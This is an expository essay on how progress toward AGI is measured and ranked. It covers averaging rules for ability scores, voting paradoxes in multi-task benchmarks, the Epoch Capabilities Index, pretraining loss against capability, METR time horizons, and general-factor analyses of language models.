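GPT-5's result is 66 times GPT-4's with the lower floor and about four times with the higher one. The choice of floor can also change which system ranks higher. A system that scored 25% on every ability would have a geometric mean of 25%, which would put it ahead of GPT-5 with the lower floor and behind it with the higher one.

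The result also depends on the units. Fourati's formula takes scores from 0 to 100, and a floor of one millionth on that scale would give GPT-5 about 10%. The 16% in the paper fits a scale from 0 to 1. The integrated measure is less sensitive to the floor, but GPT-5's score on the published profile still rises from about 23% with the lower floor to 36% with the higher one.

A floor of one millionth is hard to defend as a limit of detection. The smallest difference a hundred-question test can measure is 1%, so it cannot distinguish a competence of one in a million from none. With Fourati's floor, a model that went from 0% to 1% on memory storage would raise its geometric mean by 23 points, while going from 1% to 30% would add only another 16.

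A geometric mean needs every ability to be measured on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, and few mental tests have one. GPT-5's zero means it passed none of the memory tasks the researchers chose. If they had included a few easier tasks, it might have scored 5%, and its geometric mean would have risen from zero to about 45%, while its arithmetic mean would have risen by half a point.

Other proposals of this kind have the same difficulty. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) combines ten dimensions, including embodiment, by a weighted geometric mean. If a language model without a body scored zero on embodiment, its overall score would depend heavily on how the scale treats zeros.

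### Unequal weights

Another response to the AGI Score keeps the arithmetic mean but changes the weights. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that equal weighting isn't neutral because it makes a strong claim that all ten abilities matter equally. Reynolds argues that a slow system can still learn and reason over time, but one that retains nothing cannot build on experience.

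Reynolds sets each ability's weight with the formula λg + (1 − λ)s, where g reflects how closely the ability tracks general intelligence in human test data, and s reflects a judgement about how far other abilities depend on it. The mixing parameter λ runs from 0.6 to 0.9, so the human data always count for more than the judgement. In an illustrative set of weights, reasoning gets 14%, general knowledge and mathematics 13% each, working memory 12%, reading and writing together 12%, vision and hearing 8% each, memory storage and memory retrieval 7% each, and speed 6%.

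These weights raise GPT-4's published score from 27% to 30% and GPT-5's from 57% to 64%. This is odd, because the proposal began with the complaint that the AGI Score is too high for systems without memory. Memory storage now counts for less, so a system that lacked it but was perfect in every other respect would score 93% instead of 90%. This is probably because the weights come from human data. Almost everyone who takes an intelligence test can form new memories, so the results are little guide to a mind that cannot. Reynolds acknowledges that the weights rest on correlations, because nobody can ethically disable a person's memory to see what else fails. He suggests revising them by weakening one ability at a time in AI systems and measuring the damage to the others.

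Reynolds also proposes a separate test of durable learning, which deals with the memory problem more directly. Testers would teach a system new material, then question it in fresh sessions after one, three and seven days. A system that remembered none of the material would score near zero on this test, regardless of how its other abilities were weighted.

Changing the weights can reverse a ranking, just as changing the exponent can. If the fourth ability has weight w and the other three share the rest, A's weighted average is 90 − 80w and B's is still 60, so B ranks higher when w exceeds 37.5%. Reynolds recommends publishing the equal-weight score together with the range of scores that different values of λ produce. A difference of more than 10 points would show that the weights matter for that system, and a difference of less than 5 would show that equal weighting did no harm. With the illustrative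 weights, GPT-5's difference is about 7 points.

How abilities are divided affects both their weight in the combined score and how severely a strict rule penalizes a weakness. Reynolds notes that the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory treats memory storage and retrieval as one broad ability, whereas the AGI Score counts them separately. If they were merged, giving GPT-5 20% for memory as a whole, the arithmetic mean of the resulting nine abilities would rise modestly, from 57% to 61%. The geometric mean would rise from 15% to 54%, because the zero would already have been averaged with a better score.

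### Combining rankings instead of scores

All these rules depend on the size of the scores, so using them requires some view of how many points of memory a point of mathematics is worth. One way to avoid this question is to use only each test's ranking of the systems. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, call a benchmark "cardinal" if it combines scores and "ordinal" if it combines rankings. They treat an ordinal benchmark as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) extends the comparison to cheating by treating a developer who trains a model on a benchmark's datasets as manipulating the vote.

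Under the obvious voting rule, one system beats another if it does better on most of the tests. Here are three invented systems, ranked on three abilities.

| Place | Reasoning | Memory | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | P | Q | R |
| 2nd | Q | R | P |
| 3rd | R | P | Q |

Suppose three AI systems, P, Q and R, are compared in pairs on tests of reasoning, memory and vision, and the system that wins more tests ranks higher. P beats Q on reasoning and vision, Q beats R on reasoning and memory, and R beats P on memory and vision. Each system ranks above one rival and below the other, so this method can't identify which is closest to AGI. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in voting in 1785.

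Gordienko and colleagues found a circular ranking in HELM, a suite that scores language models on several measures. On formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. They searched through combinations of accuracy and efficiency measures and found such circles in 51 of the 57 subjects.

A cleverer voting rule can avoid circles, but it will have some other fault. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with three or more candidates and at least two voters, no rule for combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

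- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a coherent overall ranking, with no circles.
- If every voter puts A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- No single voter decides every comparison regardless of the others.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how the voters order A and B, not on where they put anyone else.

Zhang and Hardt restate the theorem for benchmarks, with tests as the voters. In practice, the last condition is the one benchmarks violate. That condition is hard to give up when measuring distance to AGI, because which of two systems is closer to a fixed goal shouldn't depend on whether a third company has released a model.

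HELM ranks models by win rate, which is how often a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task. Zhang and Hardt show how this goes wrong with three models and nine tasks. Four tasks rank the models 1, 2, 3, three tasks rank them 2, 3, 1, and two rank them 3, 1, 2. Models 1 and 2 tie with 10 wins each. Then a fourth model arrives. It loses to model 2 on all nine tasks but beats model 1 on three, so model 2 picks up nine more wins and model 1 only six. Model 2 now leads by 19 to 16, although the first three models compare with one another exactly as before. (The paper prints 17 for model 1, but its own rankings give 16.)

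This also happens with real models. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 of them on a world history test by their average place for accuracy, speed and brevity, and Claude-3-Opus came third, ahead of GPT-3.5. They then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than any of the 15. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so Claude-3-Opus dropped a place on speed while GPT-3.5 was unaffected, and GPT-3.5 moved ahead overall. They found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

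Arrow's theorem does not apply to averaged scores, because an average uses information that rankings leave out. A model's arithmetic mean does not change when another model is added. But the overall result then depends on how much a point on each task is worth. Zhang and Hardt tested how much this matters by mixing random labels into some tasks' answer keys, which shrinks the gaps between models on those tasks without changing their order. Across seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks, they found that the more the rankings differed between tasks, the more an irrelevant change could alter the overall result. A benchmark that repeats one task many times is perfectly stable, but it measures only one thing. They measured sensitivity by searching for the largest possible disturbance, so ordinary changes will usually have a smaller effect. The trade-off between diversity and stability is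 still a particular problem for AGI rankings, since a test of general ability is supposed to cover abilities on which systems differ.

How often circles occur depends on the same kind of disagreement. When Gordienko and colleagues used three measures of accuracy, which nearly always agreed, majority voting never produced a circle. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, it produced one in about 19% of cases. They suggest checking whether the majority results form a proper ranking and publishing it if they do. If they don't, a tester can report a single model that beats every other or, if there isn't one, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. For P, Q and R, that group is all three. On 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection of machine-learning tasks, this procedure gave a full ranking for 40, a single winner for another 21 and a shortlist for 18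 of the remaining 19.

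## How many benchmarks are placed on one scale

Averages and win rates work best when every system has taken the same tests, but in practice many results are missing. Developers stop running a benchmark once their models score near the maximum, and nobody runs each new benchmark on every old model. The research group Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare models despite these gaps. The index uses ideas from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

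### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is fitted

Each model m gets one number, its capability C. Each benchmark b gets two numbers, a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A model scores near 0% if its capability is far below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% if the two are equal, and near 100% if its capability is far above. The slope sets how quickly scores rise between these extremes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

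| Model's capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Solving the formula for C turns a score s into a capability: C = D + ln(s/(1 − s))/α. Suppose one model has taken only WeirdML and scored 59%, while another has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 65%. The first has a capability of about 150 and the second about 148. The second model has the higher score but the lower capability because, above 50%, the same small gain in capability adds more points on ARC-AGI than on WeirdML.

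Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so a program estimates all the numbers together by finding the values that best predict the real scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. That is only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but the benchmarks overlap enough to link models that have none in common. The estimates are least certain for the hardest benchmarks, because most models score near zero on them, where the curve is almost flat.

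Epoch AI's current version also gives a range of plausible values for each model. It puts OpenAI's o3 at 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 144.6, with an interval from 142.6 to 147.3. o3 probably ranks higher, but the intervals overlap, so the order is uncertain.

### What an index value means

Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, because the formula uses only the difference between the two. Doubling them all doesn't change the predictions either, as long as every slope is halved. These are the changes that Stevens allowed for an interval scale, so somebody has to choose the zero and the unit. The original paper gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

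The ratio between two models' capabilities is meaningless because it depends on the choice of scale. On the original scale, GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65, almost twice Claude 2.0's 1.40. If we shift and stretch that scale to put the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, Claude 2.0 lands at about 120, and GPT-5's number is only 25% higher. The ratio between two gaps stays the same, so on both scales GPT-5's lead over Claude 2.0 is about 1.5 times its lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

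Epoch AI's *FAQ* states that absolute values are meaningless by themselves and that the index has no maximum. The index can rank models and compare the gaps between them, but it cannot measure their distance to AGI because no point on the scale represents AGI.

The index works better for measuring distances between systems that are on it, because both endpoints have index values. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used it to measure how far the models in academic studies were behind the best model available when the researchers tested them. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

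If AGI were defined as the capability at which a model should score above 90% on every benchmark, it could be placed on the scale, but adding a harder benchmark, such as a new generation of ARC-AGI, would move it further away. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment that makes benchmarks comparable, so a system that scored above 90% on every benchmark would get no index value.

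The index's intervals are also open to question. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a gain from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, objects that these intervals come from modelling assumptions, much as they do for IQ. The objection is mathematically correct, because we could stretch the top half of the scale, distort the S-curve to match, and get identical predictions. Equal gaps on the index therefore represent equal gains in capability only if the original curve is the right one. The essay accepts that benchmarks can put models in roughly the right order, and saying that one model is closer than another requires only that order.

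### What one number leaves out

The index assumes that one number captures a model's capability. Its creators made this assumption for simplicity, and they write that AI capabilities "cannot be fully described by a single number". On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the index's predictions had an average R² of 0.81, where 1 would be perfect.

Some of the errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The researchers take this as weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different abilities. (A principal component analysis of almost the same data, which looks for the main dimensions along which scores vary, also found a second dimension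 that separates Claude models from others.)

Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get low values even if they are very capable in their own field. For example, if a mathematics benchmark and a vision benchmark have the same difficulty and slope, a single capability value must predict the same score on both. For a specialist that scores 90% in mathematics and 10% in vision, the best prediction is 50% on each. An all-rounder that scores 50% on both therefore gets the same index value as the specialist. A strength can make up for a weakness in the index, as it can in an arithmetic mean.

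Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for fields such as mathematics. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a model with a mathematics value of 160 and a general value of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general value of 160. These values help identify models that specialize in one field. They can't show whether models as a whole are improving faster at mathematics than at other things, because the method scales each field to match the general index.

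The choice of benchmarks still affects the result, even though nobody sets their weights by hand. The original collection probably leaned towards mathematics and reasoning, as its compilers acknowledge. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding any questions. Because the program fits all the data together, new results for other models can slightly change the value of a model that nobody has retested, so two models with nearly equal values could change places.

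### A chosen basket of tests

Artificial Analysis takes a simpler approach with its Intelligence Index. It chooses a set of tests, gives each one a weight and averages the results. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 on 27 October with these nine tests:

| Category | Test | Weight | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Gemini 4 Argon |
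| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | Muse Wonder Full |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | GPT-6 Astra |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | GPT-6 Astra |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 15% | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Claude Opus 5.5 |

Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall with 58, one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 did better on FrontierCode (46% to 42%), but Astra did better on Terminal-Bench-Science (63% to 59%) and led by 11 points on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems. Moving about 7 percentage points of weight from FrontierCode to CritPt would cancel a one-point lead, and neither set of weights is obviously wrong. The exact shift needed may differ, because Astra's CritPt score came from its high effort setting and its overall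 score came from the maximum setting.

The published totals are also whole numbers, so the true gap could be anything from just above zero to almost two points. The effort setting makes a much larger difference. Opus 5.5 scores 58 at maximum effort and 35 at low effort, though maximum effort costs ten times as much per task.

Changing the tests changes the scale. Version 5 added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science, replaced or revised three other tests, and dropped GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR. Astra scored 61 on an earlier version in September and 57 on version 5, so a reader who compared the two scores might conclude that it had got worse. The best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters the public can download or soon will be able to) was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5. Epoch AI's method handles new tests better because it keeps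 old and new results in the same fit. Artificial Analysis has launched a separate Progress Index to follow models over time on one continuous scale.

A chosen basket is easy to understand because anyone can see what counts and argue about it, whereas a benchmark's influence on the Epoch index depends on a statistical fit. But a score of 58 on the Artificial Analysis index is only an average over nine sets of tasks, which *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes as primarily text-based and in English. Like a score of 150 on Epoch AI's index, it is not a percentage of the way to AGI.

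### When pretraining loss and capability disagree

Developers can also measure a language model before running it on any benchmark. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, or piece of text, in a huge collection of text. Its pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It would be 0.69 if p were always 1/2 and 1.39 if p were always 1/4, so lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which gives 2 and 4 in these examples.

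OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that AI companies use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. He argues that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to compress, or equivalently predict, a very large body of data, and that other techniques mostly make use of that intelligence. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists his practical reasons. Loss sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't reach a ceiling as easily as benchmarks do. It can also warn of abilities that nobody has tested yet, and developers can measure it before the next stage of training.

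That next stage is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied to Pachocki that loss does not depend on this stage at all. His charts compare loss with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, and 机器之心 reports these values for four OpenAI models:

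| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four, but o3 has the highest index value, 12 points above GPT-4.5's. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also put o3 ahead, at 2.51 against 2.09, so this ordering is not specific to Anthropic's version of the index. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points on the index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning.

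Anthropic's models show the same effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their index values rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. An unreleased model from August 2026 had a better loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a slightly lower index value (175.8 against 177.4).

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the share of recent progress in open-weight reasoning models that loss doesn't capture. Among models with equally good pretraining, the Epoch index still rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so the share must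 have been larger at OpenAI for a time.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, however, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. According to 机器之心, the Epoch index did not speed up as much. The same improvement in loss has therefore come with very different gains in capability at different times, so there is no fixed conversion between the two scales.

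Another problem with loss is that, for now, published figures can rank models only within each company. OpenAI measured loss on a sample of its own code, and Mowshowitz points out that the result depends on the data and on how a model divides text into tokens. OpenAI reported 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic reported 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, but the lower figure doesn't show that Fable predicts text better.

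Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but gives three reasons not to base a limit on it alone. First, because of reinforcement learning, a limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Second, a company could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for example by changing how training ends, because customers don't buy a model for its loss. To lower a capability index, it would have to make a worse product or lie about the results. Third, companies might respond to a limit by doing more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which Kaplan thinks could be less safe, though Anthropic's evidence for this is preliminary.

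He therefore wants to keep loss as an early warning and use it alongside a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. His second reason applies differently to rankings, because companies usually want to look better in them, not worse. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise their models for particular benchmarks, so a capability index is easier to inflate than to deflate.

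Loss measures the result of pretraining, while the index measures what a finished model can do on tests, so neither scale is simply wrong about GPT-4.5 and o3. If AGI means a system that can do what people can do, the index is more relevant. Someone who thinks pretraining is the bottleneck to AGI could still reasonably consider GPT-4.5 the greater advance.

### Measuring ability in hours of work

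METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a unit that is easier to picture. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it completes with 50% probability. A system with a five-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take an expert five hours, though the system itself may take more or less time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that human time strongly predicted whether a model would succeed on a varied set of software and reasoning tasks.

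The result depends on the success rate required. METR's method treats a task's difficulty as rising steadily with the logarithm of human time. If t is the time a person needs and h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where a larger β means that success falls off more sharply as tasks get longer. Here are two invented systems:

| System | β | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
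|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.5 | 16 hours | 1 hour |
| K | 1 | 8 hours | 2 hours |

J's time horizon is twice K's at a 50% success rate but half K's at 80%. J may be more useful for hard problems where someone can check the answer and try again, and K for routine work that has to be right the first time. Anyone ranking systems by time horizon therefore also has to decide how much reliability AGI requires.

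Hours have a true zero, so one time horizon can be twice another, but this doesn't make one system twice as capable. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems from 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, while longer tasks got harder at a fairly steady rate. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

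Time horizons and the Epoch index broadly agree. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found an R² of 0.85 between a model's capability and the logarithm of its horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the horizon. This supports using either measure to order models, but both could share the same distortions, according to the Effective Altruism Forum essay. For example, both showed progress accelerating in 2024, which may have resulted from how people build tests.

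The newest models are the hardest to place. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's March 2026 estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model had nearly exhausted the test suite, which contained few very long tasks, and METR staff had often guessed how long those would take a person. The lower bound was close to the five-hour estimate for the previous version, Claude Opus 4.5. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR could say only that the later Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours.

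In November 2026, METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report from MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding, where a program can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well.

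In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A system could therefore have the longest horizon on software tasks and still lack judgement that AGI would need. More long software tasks would narrow the uncertainty about its horizon but wouldn't reveal that weakness.

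## Whether one general ability explains the scores

A single ranking loses little information if systems that do better on one test usually do better on the others. For more than a century, psychologists have studied whether people's test scores follow this pattern, and researchers now apply the same statistics to language models. They usually find that one dimension accounts for at least half of the variation in benchmark scores. They agree less about what causes that dimension, and the cause affects how far people can rely on a ranking based on it.

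### Spearman's finding in people

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published a study of 123 people, most of them pupils at a village school in Berkshire or a preparatory school for Harrow. He tested how finely they could distinguish sounds, weights or shades, and compared the results with rankings of their intelligence, some from exams and some from teachers. In the village he also asked the oldest child which of her schoolmates had the most common sense.

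Spearman used correlations to measure how well the rankings agreed. A correlation ranges from −1, where one set of scores falls as the other rises, through 0, where they have no consistent relationship, to 1, where they rise together perfectly. The correlations among six measures of school performance were all positive, ranging from 0.40 between music and telling musical notes apart to 0.83 between classics and French.

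Charles Spearman concluded that all mental tests draw on one general ability, which he called g, and on abilities specific to each test. The statistical counterpart of g is a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. In people, it typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation.

Since Spearman, researchers have repeatedly found that people's scores on different mental tests correlate, but this doesn't prove that people have a single general ability. Spearman's critic Godfrey Thomson proposed that the mind contains many small, independent units and that each test draws on a sample of them. Any two tests would then share some units, so their scores would correlate without any general ability. A later theory, mutualism, explains the correlations by proposing that separate abilities help each other develop. Krakauer (2026), in *The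 Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, therefore distinguishes g as a statistical summary from g as the cause of the scores, and Thomson could accept only the summary.

### How principal component analysis works

Principal component analysis is a common way to look for a general factor. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most among the test-takers.

| Model | Maths | Coding | Sum | Coding minus maths |
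|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 60 | −20 |
| 3 | 60 | 80 | 140 | 20 |
| 4 | 80 | 60 | 140 | −20 |

The analysis takes four steps:

1. Put the tests on an equal footing by adjusting each one to have the same mean and spread. Both tests here already have a mean of 50 and the same spread, so they need no adjustment.
2. Calculate each test's variance, which is the average squared distance from its mean. Each test has a variance of 500, which makes 1,000 in total.
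3. Find the weighted sum with the largest variance. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give a larger variance. The best weights here are 0.71 for each test, so the first component is the sum column multiplied by 0.71. Its variance is 800, or 80% of the total.
4. Look for the largest variance again, but only among weighted sums that don't correlate with the first component. Here that is the difference between the two scores, which accounts for the remaining 20%.

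With more tests, the last step repeats until no variance is left.

The first component correctly ranks models 3 and 4 above models 1 and 2. But it can't show whether 3 or 4 is better, because that depends entirely on whether maths or coding matters more. So one dimension can account for most of the variation in scores without showing which of the two best systems is ahead.

If k tests all have the same positive correlation r with one another, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The two tests in the example have a correlation of 0.6, which gives 80%. Even if the tests were unrelated and there were no general factor, the share would be 1/k, or 50% for two tests and 10% for ten. Some studies use a related method, factor analysis, which excludes the variation unique to each test, so its percentages aren't strictly comparable with those from principal component analysis.

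### What studies of language models have found

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.56, but three factors explained the scores better than one: comprehension (33% of the variation), predicting text (31%) and reasoning (17%). The statistical fit was poor, as the researchers expected with so few models, but a second method better suited to small samples produced similar groups. The three factors correlated with one another at 0.22 to 0.51, so the result does not rule out a weaker general factor behind them.

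Ilić and Gignac (2024) had much more data in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a public repository, but many were near-copies of each other, which could have inflated the correlations. Removing the copies, mainly by comparing names and sizes, left 591 models. All 66 correlations among the 12 tests were positive, with a mean of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores.

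That is a larger share than in people, but the tests were narrower. Nine of the 12 used questions from a single benchmark, MMLU, and none covered visual processing, short-term memory or speed. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor represents intelligence or only achievement, since a model may have learned the material in training without being able to solve new kinds of problems.

Two tests with a correlation of 0.73 still rank many pairs of models in opposite orders. If scores follow a bell curve, the model in a random pair that scores higher on one test also scores higher on the other about 76% of the time. With ten tests that all correlate at 0.73, one model would beat the other on every test in about 38% of pairs, compared with about 0.2% if the abilities were unrelated. A ranking that required a model to win every test would therefore leave most pairs unranked.

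Other studies have found equally strong factors. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto analysed 77 models on eight benchmarks and found that the first component explained nearly 80% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75% of the variance for 156 models on ten benchmarks. It interprets this result both as strong evidence of a general capability and as a sign that popular benchmarks measure much the same thing.

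They then gave ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The models' average on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. But scores on one version of the pattern-completion puzzles, which used images and multiple-choice answers, correlated at only 0.09. Ten models are too few for precise estimates, but the contrast suggests that a factor's strength depends partly on which tests are included.

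Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses the more varied set of benchmarks behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first component accounted for only about half the variance in scores, though its main weights were all positive and fairly even. The second component, which was borderline significant, gave positive weights to tasks where a model acts as an agent, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to vision and very hard maths. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The analysis filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may make the pattern look more regular than it is.

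All these percentages describe how models differ, so they leave out anything that every model lacks. If every model in a sample scored zero for memory storage, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, the memory test would have no variance and could not affect the general factor. The factor might then account for 90% of the variation without reflecting memory storage, which AGI requires. A group of systems that are all weak can also have a strong general factor, so finding one isn't evidence that any of them is close to AGI.

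### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer examined whether the general factor has changed as models have developed. He collected results for 39 models on 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025, but more than half of the possible scores were missing. For a comparison over time, he used four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school maths, competition maths and coding.

| Period | Models | Mean correlation | First component's share |
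|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer argues that the factor was strongest when every company was building larger models in much the same way, and weakened as companies began to specialise, for example in models that reason at length before answering.

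The 64% comes from only four models, and Krakauer acknowledges in the appendix that the standard statistical test cannot be applied to so few. Four models can differ along at most three dimensions, so the first component must account for at least a third of the variance. With random scores for four models on four tests, it would still account for about 60% on average. The last row is therefore almost no evidence about how strong the factor is now.

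Krakauer makes a better comparison between the two middle periods, each with five benchmarks and seven models. The first component's share fell from 92% to 77%, which he attributes to real differences in how companies build models. But the earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one about six, so the later models may have been closer together in overall ability. That alone would weaken the correlations between their scores. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80%, which left less room for models to differ on the easier tests.

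Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs between skills. After he removed the first component from the five-benchmark data for 19 models, 7 of the 10 correlations between the remainders were negative. Most of this follows arithmetically from removing that component. It weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remainders had to add up to about zero, and a positive one on one test required a negative one elsewhere. Five remainders of equal variance that add up to zero always have a mean correlation of −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24.

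The positive correlations that remained are more informative, because those pairs of tests seem to share something beyond general ability. Competition maths still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school maths with coding (0.53).

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, studied a much larger sample, 4,576 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They estimated the number of effective dimensions as

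1 / (p₁² + p₂² + … + p₆²)

where each p is one component's share of the variance. The result is 1 if a single component has all the variance and 6 if all six have equal shares. For the whole leaderboard it was 1.7.

Sha and Zhao then sorted the models by overall score and repeated the calculation for groups of 500. The number of dimensions fell from 2.65 in the weakest group to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. They think the developers of the strongest models train them in more varied ways. If so, a single scale works better for the upper-middle models than for the strongest, which people most want to rank.

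Which model came first also depended on how the six benchmarks were weighted. When Sha and Zhao gave them random weights, the leading model changed in 38% of trials. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st in maths.

### Why scores might rise together

Language models differ from Spearman's pupils in ways that could produce a strong factor without a single underlying ability. Developers design each new model to improve on earlier ones, so in a sample that covers several years, newer models tend to score higher on all the tests. Krakauer estimated this effect by removing the steady improvement over time from the scores of 19 models. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so progress over time explains some of the factor but not most of it.

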